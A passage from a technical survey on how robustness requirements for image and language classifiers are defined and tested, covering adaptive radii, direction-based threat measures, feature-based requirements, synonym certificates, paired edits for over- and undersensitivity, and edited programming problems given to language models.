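But distance can't be the whole explanation. Engstrom and colleagues started from noise, far outside any training ball, and still obtained images that resembled the target. Salvatore and colleagues used their most robust networks to turn noise into recognisable horses and deer. Adversarial training evidently improves a network's behaviour far outside the training balls too, but doesn't make it reliable there.

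The search method also affects the results. Engstrom and colleagues followed a network's features and then checked whether the result made sense to people. Balasubramanian and colleagues, and Reznik and colleagues, searched for images on which a network is wrong or two networks disagree. Suppose a network agrees with people on 95% of the images a generator can produce. A search for mistakes will return images from the other 5%, so the network will seem to match people very poorly. One would expect both kinds of result from a network whose classes are closer to people's than an ordinary network's are, but still far from matching them.

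One could test the role of distance by generating images that move away from photographs in small steps and recording at each step how often ordinary and robust networks agree with people. If Reznik and colleagues are right, the advantage of robust networks should shrink with distance from the photographs.

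## Robustness definitions that follow the class boundary

A norm ball has the same size around every input, regardless of where the classes lie. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, counts the norm and the radius as part of the robustness specification. Researchers can therefore replace a ball that fits the classes badly and still require a constant answer on a set of inputs. They have proposed several replacements, which all use some information about the classes and differ mainly in where it comes from.

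### A separate radius for each input

Chowdhury and Urner compare the classifier with the lowest robust loss at radius r to the Bayes classifier, the most accurate classifier possible for a given source of data. They prove that if at most a share ε of the data lies within distance r of the Bayes classifier's boundary, the robust classifier's ordinary error rate is within ε of the lowest possible. If every input also has one definite label, the two classifiers disagree on at most a share ε of the data. But for some sources of data, a slightly larger radius makes them disagree on half of it.

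Their adaptive robust loss lets the radius vary from one input to the next. Write B_h(x) for the largest ball around x on which a classifier h gives a single answer, and b for the Bayes classifier. The loss of h at an input x with label y is 1 if

h(x) ≠ y, or B_h(x) does not contain all of B_b(x),

and 0 otherwise. So h has to be right at x and keep its answer at least as far out as the Bayes classifier does. Under this loss, the Bayes classifier has only its ordinary errors.

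Chowdhury and Urner acknowledge that one cannot simply estimate this loss from a sample, because it depends on the Bayes classifier. Their empirical version uses only labelled examples. For each example x, let ρ(x) be the distance to the nearest example with a different label. The classifier must assign x's label to every point within c·ρ(x) of x, where c is a constant the designer chooses.

If c is at most 1/2, these requirements never contradict each other. If two examples with different labels are a distance D apart, neither can have a ρ greater than D, so their radii add up to at most 2cD, which is no more than D. Their balls can touch but not overlap, so no input has to get two labels.

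In the one-dimensional example, the true boundary is at 0. In addition to −0.9 (minus) and 0.3 (plus), the data now include 2.7 (plus), which is much further from the minus class than 0.3 is.

| Example | Distance to nearest other label | Ball at c = 1/2 | Ball at c = 1/4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −0.9 (minus) | 1.2 | −1.5 to −0.3 | −1.2 to −0.6 |
| 0.3 (plus) | 1.2 | −0.3 to 0.9 | 0 to 0.6 |
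| 2.7 (plus) | 3.6 | 0.9 to 4.5 | 1.8 to 3.6 |

A fixed radius could be at most 0.6 here, but the adaptive rule gives the point 2.7 a radius of 1.8. With c = 0.6, the balls around −0.9 and 0.3 would overlap between −0.42 and −0.18, so no classifier could meet both requirements.

Requirements that don't contradict each other can still be wrong. At c = 1/2, a classifier has to label every input from −0.3 upwards as plus, although the inputs between −0.3 and 0 are minus. The true labelling therefore fails, and the only threshold that passes is −0.3. At c = 1/4 the true labelling passes, but the three examples alone don't show that 1/4 is small enough, because that depends on where the true boundary is.

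This problem would be serious on images. The minimum distance between MNIST training digits of different classes is 0.737, so c = 1/2 would give every digit a radius of at least 0.37, and edits of 0.3 are enough to change some digits. On CIFAR-10, c would have to be below about 0.15 to give even the closest pair of photographs a radius under the usual 8/255.

In *Robustness Should Not Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Chowdhury and Urner (2022) also propose adding random points from each ball to the training data. They prove that a classifier that copies the label of the nearest training example still approaches perfect accuracy as the data grow, provided that c is at most 1/2 and the labels are definite. They present this as a reason to think robustness and accuracy are compatible. But the proof covers only accuracy on inputs that the data source produces, and in the example the source produces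 none between −0.3 and 0.

### Regions that are not balls

Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri (2021), in *Consistent Non-Parametric Methods for Maximizing Robustness*, give up the ball as well as the fixed radius. Their neighbourhood-preserving region around x is

A robustness definition can follow the class boundary by requiring the classifier to give the same label to x and to every input z that is closer to x than to the nearest input of the other class.

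In the example, the region around 0.3 is everything above −0.3, with no upper limit because there are no minus inputs above 0.3. The region around 2.7 is everything above 0.9, and the region around −0.9 is everything below −0.3.

Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri pair these regions with a classifier that agrees with the Bayes classifier wherever data occur and gives any other input the label of the nearest place where data do occur. This classifier is as accurate as possible even when an attacker can move each input anywhere in its region. They also prove that enlarging every region would reduce accuracy, although one can enlarge some regions by shrinking others.

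Ordinary methods can approach this ideal with enough data, but they need more data than they would for accuracy alone. Suppose inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and an input x is plus with probability x. A classifier that takes a vote among the k nearest of n training examples becomes accurate as n grows if k grows without limit, however slowly, and k/n shrinks to zero. For the classifier to also be robust on regions close to the ideal ones, k must grow faster than the logarithm of n. If k is smaller, the vote is wrong somewhere in the region, and one wrong answer means the classifier is not robust there.

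The regions fix the problem of unequal distances, but they assume that an input where no data occur has the same class as the nearest data. The edited digits violate this assumption. By the triangle inequality, a training digit edited by 0.3 in ℓ∞ is still at least 0.437 from every MNIST training digit outside its original class. If we treat the training digits as the data, all the edits of 0.3 that changed people's answers lie inside the original digit's region, and a classifier that satisfies the definition misclassifies them all.

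Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri also define smaller regions, in which the distance from z to x must be less than κ times the distance from z to the other class. With κ = 1/3, the region around 0.3 runs from 0 to 0.9 and, by coincidence, ends exactly at the true boundary. Choosing κ raises the same difficulty as choosing c.

### Threat that depends on direction

A pattern of noise and a pineapple painted over a goldfinch can have the same ℓ2 size, so no choice of radius separates them. Muthukumar and colleagues therefore measure a perturbation by its direction as well as its size. They call a direction u unsafe at x if moving far enough along it leads to an input of another class, and write g(x, u) for the distance at which the class first changes. The projected displacement of a perturbation δ is

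threat(x, δ) = max over unsafe u of max(⟨δ, u⟩, 0) / g(x, u),

where ⟨δ, u⟩ is the distance that δ covers in the direction u. The classifier must keep its label under all perturbations with a threat of at most 1.

Every perturbation that changes the true label has a threat above 1, so a classifier that always gives the true label satisfies the definition at every input. The definition still excludes some harmless changes. Suppose the class boundary is a vertical line one unit to the right of x, and δ moves three units straight up, never crossing the line. The diagonal direction up and to the right is unsafe and reaches the line after 1.41 units, and δ covers 2.12 units in that direction, so its threat is 2.12/1.41, or 1.5.

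Calculating g(x, u) requires knowing the true classes. In practice, Muthukumar and colleagues store 50 varied training images per class and treat the direction from x to each stored image of another class as unsafe. They set g in that direction to half the distance between x and the stored image, because the class must change somewhere between the two.

Suppose x is at (0, 0) and the only stored image of another class is at (4, 0). The unsafe direction is (1, 0), and g is 2. The perturbation (1, 3) has a length of 3.16 but a threat of 0.5. The shorter perturbation (3, 0) has a threat of 1.5, and (−3, 0), which leads away from the other class, has a threat of 0.

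They compared this measure with ℓ∞ and with DreamSim, a network that estimates how similar two images look to people. The table gives each measure's values for one photograph of a lionfish, with each corruption at the highest severity they compared. The last row gives the limits above which they count a change as a high threat.

| Change | ℓ∞ | Projected displacement | DreamSim |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
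| Replacement by another class | 0.90 | 3.30 | 0.64 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.88 | 0.51 | 0.36 |
| Motion blur | 0.66 | 0.43 | 0.18 |
| Snow | 0.82 | 2.53 | 0.53 |
| Higher brightness | 0.47 | 1.41 | 0.20 |
| Limit | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 |

Unlike ℓ∞, projected displacement separates noise from a change of class. Across 5,000 ImageNet photographs, it admits most of the corruptions and excludes the differences between classes. DreamSim does about as well, but its mistakes are different. In this example, DreamSim wrongly excludes noise. Projected displacement wrongly excludes a brighter picture, probably because many stored photographs of other classes are brighter than the lionfish.

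A more serious weakness is that the label-changing perturbations in this test were differences between two whole photographs, which are very large. The edit that turned a goldfinch into a pineapple had an ℓ2 size of only 19. ImageNet photographs are typically about 130 apart, so g is typically about 65, and the threat of this edit is at most 19/65, or about 0.3. It could exceed 1 only if a stored image of another class lay within 38 of the goldfinch. The estimated measure would therefore most likely permit the edit, and a classifier that satisfied it would classify the pineapple as a goldfinch.

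Muthukumar and colleagues also tested six robust ImageNet networks under ℓ∞ attacks of size 16/255, and again after shrinking the perturbations so that their threat was also at most 16/255. Accuracy rose for every network, from 25% to 32% for the best and from 4% to 17% for the worst. Weakening an attack should raise accuracy in any case, so the increase is weak evidence for their interpretation that the new limit removes unsafe perturbations. The new limit is also a threat of about 0.06, far below the threat of 1 that they consider safe. An ℓ∞ perturbation of 16/255 has an ℓ2 size of at most about 24, which typically gives a threat below 0.4, so almost nothing in the original ball was unsafe by their measure.

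The permitted set is convex, which makes it easy to adapt existing attacks but causes the same problem with shifted images as a norm ball does. More information about the task can refine the threat measure. If a program marks which pixels belong to the object, the measure can count only changes to those pixels. In one example, this lowers the threat of a corruption to the background alone from 1.4 to 0, while the threat of a corruption to the object rises from 0.68 to 1.78.

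### Distances learned from human judgements

DreamSim takes another approach and trains a pretrained network to reproduce people's judgments of image similarity. In the usual experiment, a person sees a reference image and two variants and picks the variant that looks closer to the reference. Training adjusts the network until it also assigns that variant the smaller distance from the reference. A robustness requirement can then cover all images within a chosen learned distance of x, as with a norm.

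Such a distance can reflect shapes and textures that pixel norms do not. But it needs a large set of human judgements, and Muthukumar and colleagues point out that for some tasks even experts struggle to judge how similar two inputs are.

Similarity judgements also differ from judgements of class membership. If one faint stroke turns a 3 into an 8, the two digits look alike, and a good model of similarity should place them close together even though they belong to different classes. Muthukumar and colleagues give the opposite example of a hen and an ostrich, which look different but are both birds. If the task is only to recognise birds, a small radius around the hen excludes the ostrich, while a large one may include other animals.

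The standard objection is that the distance is itself the output of a neural network, so an attacker can search for images on which it is wrong. The permitted set would then include visible edits with a small computed distance, even if they changed the class, and exclude invisible edits with a large one. Researchers have responded with perceptual distances that come with robustness proofs, such as LipSim. But each proof covers only a specified set of perturbations, so researchers still have to choose a perturbation set, now for the distance.

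The objection matters less when no attacker is trying to fool the distance metric. DreamSim worked well in the comparison above at separating blur and noise from changes of class. But if DreamSim is used to define which changes an attacker may make, the attacker can try to fool DreamSim as well as the classifier.

### Requirements about named features

Everything so far defines a set of images by a distance or a region. Engineers usually write requirements in words instead. Mozumder, Toledo and colleagues (2025), in *RBT4DNN*, use requirements of the form "if the input has these features, then the output must satisfy this condition". Two of their 23 examples are:

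- If the digit is a 3 and is very thick, then the model must label it as 3.
- If a vehicle is within 10 metres, in front and in the same lane, then the model must not accelerate.

A requirement about thick 3s covers many images that are far apart in every norm, and it excludes a 3 edited into an 8. Testing the requirement involves connecting its words to pixels. Mozumder and colleagues first label the training images with the features. One program measures the thickness, slant and height of digits, and another derives lanes and distances in driving scenes from a map of the objects. They then train an image generator on the images that satisfy the "if" part of the requirement, generate new images and check the model's outputs on them.

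They tested a digit classifier with an ordinary accuracy of 99.49%. It passed about 97% of the tests of five requirements for digits and did worse on very thick 7s. On ImageNet, they required that an animal with feathers, wings, a beak and two legs get one of 59 bird labels. Across four such requirements, three models passed between 93.7% and 99.5% of the tests. Failing one of these tests is worse than an ordinary error because the model didn't name the right kind of animal.

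The weak point is generating images from written requirements. Another driving requirement was that the model accelerate at a green light if no vehicle is within 10 metres ahead. People inspected 30 of the failures and found a vehicle within 10 metres in every image, so the requirement didn't apply to any of them. After Mozumder and colleagues removed misleading images from the generator's training data, only one of 1,000 tests failed. For a requirement to slow down at a red light, the images were correct, but many of the lights were far down the road, so the requirement itself needed a distance limit.

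*SEFAR* (Mozumder, Pasareanu and colleagues, 2026) uses named features to test for oversensitivity. It starts with images on which a model meets a requirement, changes one feature that shouldn't matter using an image-editing model, and checks whether the original model still meets the requirement. One requirement was that if there is a vehicle ahead, a driving model should not accelerate. The model broke this requirement in 39.7% of tests that changed the vehicle's color to green and 11.3% of tests that changed it to blue. According to automatic checks, 93.4% of all the edited images still satisfied the "if" part of their requirement, so faulty edits are unlikely to explain the result for green.

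This test makes sense only if the changed feature is irrelevant to the requirement. If the rule is not to pass a stopped school bus, turning the bus into a saloon car changes the right answer. *SEFAR* leaves it to experts in the field to decide which features are irrelevant. The test also detects only answers that change when they shouldn't, so a model that never accelerates would pass the test with the green vehicle.

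### Certificates for changes described in words

Generated tests can find failures but can't prove that there are none. *Semantic Robustness Certification for Vision-Language Models* (Yang, Montague and colleagues, 2026) offers such proofs for models that compare images with text. These models turn both into lists of numbers, called embeddings, and give an image the class whose description has the embedding most similar to the image's.

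The user describes a change with two phrases, such as "a photo of a gyoza" and "a photo of triangular gyoza". The embeddings of the two phrases span a plane. The method takes the part of the image's embedding that lies in this plane and rotates it from its starting angle towards the second phrase, leaving the rest alone. At an angle φ, the difference between the scores of any two classes is

A cos φ + B sin φ + C,

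with A, B and C fixed by the image and the phrases. Solving for the angles at which this is zero gives every point where the answer can change. For one photograph of a gyoza, the answer stays "gyoza" for the first 77% of the way to "triangular" and then becomes "samosa".

The user doesn't need to collect training images for each kind of change. The calculation is exact for embeddings, but nobody knows precisely which pictures correspond to the points along the path. To check this, the team compared its paths with sequences of images, measuring the share of each over which the answer stays the same. For artificial image sequences, the average difference between the two shares ranged from 0% to 9.6%. For real photographs, it reached 26.8%, for aircraft seen from different angles. The real photographs are not an independent reference, because the same kind of model had put them in order.

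The certificate also doesn't establish whether a change of answer is a mistake. A triangular gyoza is still a gyoza, so the switch to "samosa" would be oversensitivity, but some people might also call a very triangular one a samosa. Deciding between these readings takes a human label, as it does for a norm ball.

### Does the definition already contain the classifier?

The exact versions of these definitions all take the true classes as given. The adaptive robust loss uses the Bayes classifier, the neighbourhood-preserving regions use the set of inputs in each class, and projected displacement uses the distance to the class boundary. One can object that this is circular, because anyone who could write a specification that followed the classes exactly would already have a perfect classifier and wouldn't need to train another. The lemma about aligned distances is one form of this objection.

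Under projected displacement, every image of another class has an exact threat above 1, so an image whose threat relative to a labelled 3 is at most 1 must itself be a 3. Anyone who could calculate exact threats could therefore use them to label images. Muthukumar and colleagues note that one can rewrite their estimate of the threat as a neural network with about 7.5 billion parameters, which are the pixel values of the stored photographs.

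Stating requirements in terms of named features moves the circularity to recognising those features. Deciding whether a requirement about wavy hair applies means recognising wavy hair, and the detector that Mozumder and colleagues trained for it was only 70.8% accurate. The dataset's labels were wrong for five of ten sampled images on which their detectors disagreed with the labels.

The objection seems right about the exact versions. Using estimates instead doesn't fully avoid the problem, because an estimate that covers every input will be wrong on some of them, and the specification then requires the wrong answer for those inputs. At c = 1/2, this happens between −0.3 and 0.

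But a specification, like a list of harmless edits, doesn't have to cover every input. At c = 1/4, the balls in the one-dimensional example leave the inputs between −0.6 and 0 uncovered. We only need to know that the boundary is outside the balls, not where it lies in that gap. Mozumder and colleagues choose their driving requirements similarly. Virginia law forbids following another vehicle too closely, which is hard to define exactly. Their requirement forbids only accelerating within 10 metres of the vehicle ahead, which is shorter than any legal following distance, so a model that breaks the requirement also breaks the law.

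Passing a partial specification proves less than passing a full one. At c = 1/4, a threshold of −0.3 passes along with the true one. Adding requirements narrows the gap, and some can cover cases where the answer has to change. Under the driving requirements, the model must slow down at a red light and accelerate at a green one with no vehicle close ahead. A model that gives the same output for both scenes violates at least one of these requirements, so a partial specification can also detect undersensitivity.

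A second reply is that a checker doesn't have to do the classifier's job. A self-driving car must react to its camera within a fraction of a second, but a checker can run overnight, use ten people's judgments of each image, or use a simulator that records every vehicle's position. Its task can also be much narrower. A program can measure the thickness of a stroke without being able to tell a 3 from an 8, and a person can confirm that an edit changed only the colour of a car without knowing how to drive.

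This reply works best for testing before a model is deployed, when there is time and someone controls the inputs. It is weaker against an attacker, because extra time doesn't make a network harder to fool. It also fails if the checker learned from the same data and makes the same mistakes as the model. For example, if both treat a background as part of a bird, the checker won't catch the errors this causes.

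## Edits to text that keep or change the meaning

Text has no natural counterpart to the ℓ2 or ℓ∞ norm, because a word can't change by a small amount the way a pixel's brightness can. The closest measure is word-edit distance, the smallest number of word insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one sentence into another. It resembles ℓ0, which counts changed pixels.

| Sentence | Word edits from the first | Same meaning as the first? |
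| --- | --- | --- |
| The medicine is safe for children | 0 | yes |
| The medicine is not safe for children | 1 | no |
| Kids can take this drug without danger | 7 | yes |

The third sentence shares no words with the first, so changing the first into the third takes six replacements and one insertion. A ball of radius 1 around the first sentence contains its negation. A ball of radius 7 contains the paraphrase, but also every other sentence of up to seven words, because seven edits are enough to overwrite the original. Counting letters instead of words doesn't help, since adding two letters turns "safe" into "unsafe".

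Whether "not" changes the label also depends on the task. In *NLP Verification*, Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2024) count negation among the edits that keep the label. Their classifiers recognise medical queries, or questions about whether the user is talking to a robot. "Are you a robot?" and "Aren't you a robot?" call for the same disclosure.

### Sets of synonyms

Researchers often list the edits they consider harmless instead of measuring the size of an edit. In the most common version, each word has a set of synonyms, and the perturbation set contains every sentence formed by keeping each word or replacing it with one of its synonyms. A ten-word sentence with five options per word, including the original, gives 5¹⁰ sentences, or about 9.8 million.

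A certificate can cover all of these rewordings at once. A language network first converts each word into a list of numbers, called its embedding. For each position in the sentence, one can take the smallest box that contains the embeddings of all the allowed words, then compute bounds through the network layer by layer, as for images. This method does not scale well to large pretrained models. For these, Ye and colleagues (2020) developed SAFER, which classifies many randomly reworded copies of a sentence and derives a guarantee that holds with high probability.

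Neither kind of certificate shows that the substitutes fit the sentence. Chen and colleagues choose synonyms whose embeddings are close, and in one of their examples "the whole race of human kind" becomes "the whole competition of human kind". Casadio and colleagues note that changing "good" to "best" can affect whether one sentence follows from another.

Chen and colleagues cite earlier human studies in which synonym edits kept the meaning and label most of the time. This is reassuring for an average test result, but a certificate covers every sentence in the set, including any whose label has changed. The set also leaves out most paraphrases. For example, replacing words in the table's first sentence with synonyms one at a time cannot produce the third, so a certified classifier may still be oversensitive to that paraphrase.

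A certificate for text can also target undersensitivity. Welbl and colleagues (2020) certified that a model does not become more confident in its answer when someone deletes words from the input. This requirement does not involve deciding which words are synonyms.

### Regions of embedding space

Another approach converts the whole sentence into one embedding and draws a region around it. The region can include paraphrases that share no words with the original if their embeddings are close to the original's. Casadio and colleagues compared an ℓ∞ ball, which they call a cube, with a box drawn around the embeddings of a sentence and several automatic rewordings of it.

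They measured how many regions a verification program could prove constant, and what share of a large set of new rewordings fell inside any of the regions.

| Region | Robot questions: regions verified | Robot questions: rewordings inside | Medical queries: regions verified | Medical queries: rewordings inside |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cube, radius 0.005 | 88.67% | 1.95% | 97.86% | 0.09% |
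| Cube, radius 0.05 | 0.00% | 38.47% | 5.00% | 28.49% |
| Box around rewordings | 1.80% | 47.67% | 50.09% | 28.74% |

The small cubes have excellent verification scores, but only 10 of 11,209 rewordings of medical queries fell inside one. Proofs about these cubes are valid, but almost none of the points they cover correspond to a sentence anyone could write.

The boxes do better than the large cubes, which supports using examples of rewording to shape the region. A slower and more exact verification program raised the verified share of boxes to 11.69% for robot questions and 61.57% for medical queries. However, the coverage figures make the boxes look somewhat better than they are, because they count rewordings inside all the boxes, verified or not, and because the same kinds of editing program produced both the boxes and the rewordings.

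A region can also contain sentences with a different meaning. Casadio and colleagues give the example of someone who says they like chatting to a human and asks "are you one?" A language model rephrased this as a question about whether the listener enjoys conversation, dropping the question of whether the listener is a robot. If the new question's embedding lies in a verified region, the classifier provably treats it as a robot question, which is the same problem as with the certified digit classifier.

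Such sentences are hard to find because the embedding can't be reversed. A person can look at any image in a norm ball, but most points in an embedding region don't correspond to any text. Casadio and colleagues shrink their largest regions to exclude known sentences of the other class, but the regions may still contain sentences of that class that aren't in the dataset.

### When only the context changes

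Kekatos, Nestoridis and colleagues (2026) argue in *SoK*, a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, that an ℓ∞ ball is the wrong specification for systems that check information. People who run influence campaigns paraphrase claims, crop pictures and write new captions, and none of these edits lies within a small ball. Kekatos and colleagues accept that synonym certificates solve part of the problem.

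The remaining part is harder because the misleading item may be genuine. A real photograph can illustrate the wrong event, and someone can apply a real statistic to the wrong population. The photograph's pixels don't change, so the edit has size zero in every norm. A classifier given only the photograph receives the same input and must produce the same output. Training can't fix this unless the classifier is also given the claim and its context.

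Kekatos and colleagues therefore call for specifications of how a claim relates to its evidence and context. They propose starting with a set of edits that includes limited paraphrase, shortened quotations and changed dates, then finding out whether anyone can compute useful bounds over it. They argue about which attacks matter but don't measure how common each one is. Certificates for small pixel changes still have some use, for example when an attacker adds faint noise to fool a detector of manipulated images, but they don't cover an authentic picture with a false caption.

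### Testing with pairs of edits

Researchers can test for both failures without measuring distance by writing some edits that should change the answer and others that should not. In *Adversarial Over-Sensitivity and Over-Stability Strategies for Dialogue Models*, Niu and Bansal (2018) used this approach to test programs that reply to technical questions about the Ubuntu operating system. They scored each reply by how well its technical verbs matched those in the real reply. The table shows the results for one of their models. The similarity columns compare average word embeddings before and after the edit, and 1 means the averages point in the same direction.

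| Edit to the conversation | Should the reply change? | Score | Similarity of conversations | Similarity of replies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | | 5.94 | | |
| Swap neighbouring words | no | 6.10 | 1.00 | 0.71 |
| Paraphrase with a network | no | 4.25 | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| Add "not" | yes | 6.06 | 0.96 | 0.69 |
| Replace words with antonyms | yes | 5.85 | 0.98 | 0.66 |

Paraphrasing lowered the score considerably, but adding "not" or using an antonym made no significant difference. The score compares each reply with the reply to the original conversation, so it should have fallen when the meaning was reversed. Adding "not" did change the wording of the replies, about as much as swapping neighbouring words did.

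On average, the embeddings place a negated conversation much closer to the original than a paraphrased one, so a similarity threshold low enough to admit the typical paraphrase would also admit the typical negation. The embeddings come from a weak 2018 model, and newer models may separate paraphrases from negations better.

Niu and Bansal found a more extreme case in a task where two programs chat to find which entry their databases have in common. The programs succeeded 94% of the time with normal conversations and 95% when every word except the names of the entries was random. They evidently ignored the rest of the conversation.

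For edits that should change the reply, Niu and Bansal penalised the model during training unless the original reply was clearly more probable after the original conversation than after the edited one. Training on the edits lowered the score after adding "not" from 6.06 to 5.01, as intended, while the score on unedited conversations was 6.07.

Others extended paired testing to more tasks. Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) asked people to edit film reviews just enough to reverse the verdict, and called the result counterfactually augmented data. Classifiers trained only on the original reviews did poorly on the edited ones, but those trained on both sets did well on both. In *Undersensitivity in neural reading comprehension*, Welbl and colleagues (2020) searched for changes to a question, such as a different name, that left a model's answer the same but raised its confidence.

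Two other projects from 2020 turned the idea into general test methods. CheckList, by Ribeiro and colleagues, includes invariance tests, in which an edit should leave the model's answer the same, and directional tests, in which an edit should move the answer in a known direction. For example, adding an insult to a message about an airline should not make a model rate the message as more positive. Gardner and colleagues had experts edit test examples by hand, usually to change the correct answer. Models did substantially worse on the resulting groups of edited examples, called contrast sets, than on the original tests.

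Paired tests don't require a limit on the size of an edit, but someone still has to decide the correct label after each edit. They also cover only the kinds of edits their makers thought of.

### Balanced Adversarial Training

Chen and colleagues used paired edits to test whether training language classifiers against oversensitivity makes them undersensitive. They used two tasks. One is to decide whether a sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The other is to decide whether two questions from the website Quora mean the same thing.

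Their synonym attack may replace any number of words and succeeds if the classifier changes a correct answer. Their antonym attack replaces one word and succeeds if the classifier keeps its answer. One classifier still labeled two questions as duplicates after the antonym attack replaced "difference" with "sameness" in one of them.

They compared ordinary training with three alternatives. A2T is adversarial training on synonym edits that fool the current model. SAFER trains on random synonym edits. Their own method, Balanced Adversarial Training, uses both synonyms and antonyms. The table shows how often the attacks succeeded against BERT, a widely used language model from 2018, so lower numbers are better.

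| Training | Sentence pairs: synonym attack | Sentence pairs: antonym attack | Question pairs: synonym attack | Question pairs: antonym attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 36.6% | 57.5% | 21.2% | 44.9% |
| A2T | 21.7% | 56.5% | 14.7% | 36.3% |
| SAFER | 10.6% | 63.3% | 4.8% | 50.1% |
| Balanced | 25.7% | 34.3% | 15.7% | 16.2% |

SAFER reduced oversensitivity but increased undersensitivity. Across six combinations of model and dataset, it lowered the success rate of the synonym attack by 5 to 26 points and raised that of the antonym attack by 2 to 11 points.

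A2T, by contrast, left the antonym attack's success rate about the same or lowered it on the same model and tasks. With a second model, RoBERTa, the rate rose by only one or two points. The paper's statement that standard adversarial training may increase undersensitivity is therefore based mainly on the SAFER results. The two methods may differ because SAFER makes the classifier much more stable than A2T does.

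Balanced Adversarial Training works on the classifier's internal representation of a sentence. Let x be the original, s a version with synonyms and a a version with an antonym. The better of its two variants adds the following term to the usual training loss, where d is a distance between representations that lies between 0 and 1, and m is a margin that Chen and colleagues set to 1:

max(0, d(x, s) + m − d(x, a)).

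If the synonym version is at distance 0.2 from the original and the antonym version is at 0.1, the term is 1.1. Changing these distances to 0.1 and 0.8 respectively lowers the term to 0.3. Training therefore moves the synonym version closer to the original and the antonym version further away.

This made both attacks less successful than after ordinary training, with almost no loss of accuracy, for both models on both tasks. The method protected against synonym swaps much less well than SAFER, so it gives up some stability for sensitivity. But it shows that a classifier with ordinary training can improve on both failures at once.

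No person checked whether each antonym edit changed the label, and Chen and colleagues admit that some don't. For example, if a sentence says that the weather is great and people should go out and have fun, changing "great" to "bad" doesn't affect whether the sentence recommends outdoor activities. A classifier that keeps its answer is right, but the antonym figures still include this as a successful attack.

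The method was also tested on the same kind of edit used in its training. In the spanning-tree experiment, sensitivity to one kind of edit was a poor predictor of sensitivity to another. The same may be true here, since SAFER made models less sensitive to added or removed negation in the question pairs but had no clear effect in the sentence pairs.

### Edited programming problems

Current language models write whole programs, so testing one label per input no longer covers much of what they do. In *Small Edits, Big Consequences*, Ismailov and Asanova (2025) edited 50 problems from LeetCode, a website of programming exercises, and gave them to six leading models, including GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They used three kinds of edit, which deleted words, replaced an ordinary word with obscure jargon, or changed a key word, such as "max" to "min". They applied up to ten edits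 of the same kind to each problem, one after another.

They then ran each program on the tests for the *original* problem. A pass means that the model solved the original problem. They repeated the experiment with the function's descriptive name replaced by "solved".

| Edit | Passes with the function name kept | Passes with the name hidden |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Deletion | 85% | 65% |
| Jargon | 56% | 46% |
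| Changed word | 46% | 34% |

The two headline results are that 85% of cases still passed after 90% of the prompt was removed, and that only 54% of outputs responded to a changed word. Both come from the three models without extended reasoning, because Ismailov and Asanova ran the reasoning models only on the jargon and changed-word problems with hidden names.

The deletion result is less alarming than it sounds. Deleting 10% of the remaining words ten times leaves 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, of the prompt, so the procedure as described removes 65% of the words rather than 90%. The models also still saw the function's name and inputs, and a programmer can guess the task from a name like "lengthOfLongestSubstring" without any description. Asking for clarification might have been better, but the prompt required code.

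The 54% is more worrying but hard to interpret. The models failed about 8% to 15% of the problems before any edits, so some of the failures counted as reactions would have happened anyway. Subtracting them leaves roughly 39% to 46%. A program that fails the old tests may also fail to solve the new problem. However, some edited problems may have the same answers as the originals on the available tests, in which case passing them is correct.

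The 46% average also combines problems with one changed word and problems with ten. After the tenth change, fewer than 30% of programs from most of the models passed the old tests, so the models must have ignored the early changes more than 46% of the time. For undersensitivity, the case of a single changed word matters most.

### Do memorised problems explain it?

LeetCode problems and their solutions are widely available online, so a model may recognise a problem and reproduce a solution from its training data. Hiding the function name raised the share of outputs that reacted to a changed word from 54% to 66%, which fits this explanation.

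But the name is also part of the instructions. If a function is called "maxProfit" and the text asks for the minimum, the prompt contradicts itself, and a model that has never seen the problem might reasonably follow the name. Hiding the name removes both the contradiction and a cue to recall the old problem, so this comparison can't separate the two explanations. Even with the name hidden, a third of the programs still solved the old problem. The input format and the rest of the wording remained, and either could have triggered a known solution.

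One jargon example seems to show models recalling the original problem, but it is also ambiguous. The original asks for the number of segments in a text, where a segment is a run of "non-space characters". The edit replaced "characters" with "phonemes" (units of speech sound), and all six models still split the text at spaces. It isn't clear what else a sensible programmer would do, since written text contains no phonemes.

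Memorisation probably explains some of the undersensitivity, but the experiment doesn't show how much. A better experiment would compare old problems with ones published after the models were trained, and give every edited problem its own tests. If memorisation is the cause, models should follow the changed word much more often on the new problems. Ismailov and Asanova recommend grading on the edited task, but don't do so in their study.

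Extended reasoning didn't help these models. With jargon, the reasoning versions solved the old problem 4 percentage points more often than the ordinary ones, and with changed words the difference was not significant. The reasoning could also mislead a reader, because when a jargon edit noticeably changed a model's written explanation, the program still passed the old tests more than half of the time. All six models date from the first half of 2025, so the percentages may not hold for models from late 2026.

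### Different wordings of the same request

Language models also have the opposite failure, changing their predictions when the meaning stays the same. In *Semantic Sensitivities and Inconsistent Predictions*, Arakelyan, Liu and Augenstein (2024) took sentence pairs that a model had labelled correctly and reworded the second sentence in five ways. They kept a rewording only if the same model predicted that it and the original implied each other. Two people checked 100 of these rewordings and considered 99% equivalent to the originals.

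At least one of five rewordings changed the model's answer for 12.9% of the pairs, and for 23.7% on datasets unlike the training data. The models' answers were inconsistent, because they classified two sentences as having the same meaning and then treated them differently. A single random rewording would change the answer less often.

Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, looked for a cause inside the network. Let h be the list of numbers that a model computes for a prompt at some layer, and Δh the difference between two prompts with the same meaning. If Δh is small, then approximately

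|change in the log-probability of the next word| ≤ ‖gradient‖ · ‖Δh‖,

where the gradient measures how fast the log-probability changes with h. In one model with 3 billion parameters, ‖Δh‖ grew from nearly 0 in the first layers to about 70 in the last. An image classifier, by contrast, moved pictures of the same class closer together through most of its layers. Liu and Chu conclude that language models spread out prompts with the same meaning instead of grouping them.

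That comparison is not quite fair, because they scaled the image classifier's lists to length 1 before measuring distances, and a distance of 70 is possible only without such scaling. Part of the growth could come from the lists getting longer in later layers. A large upper bound also doesn't show that the answer changes much. A further experiment provides stronger support. When they forced Δh to zero at a chosen layer, the model became less sensitive to wording.

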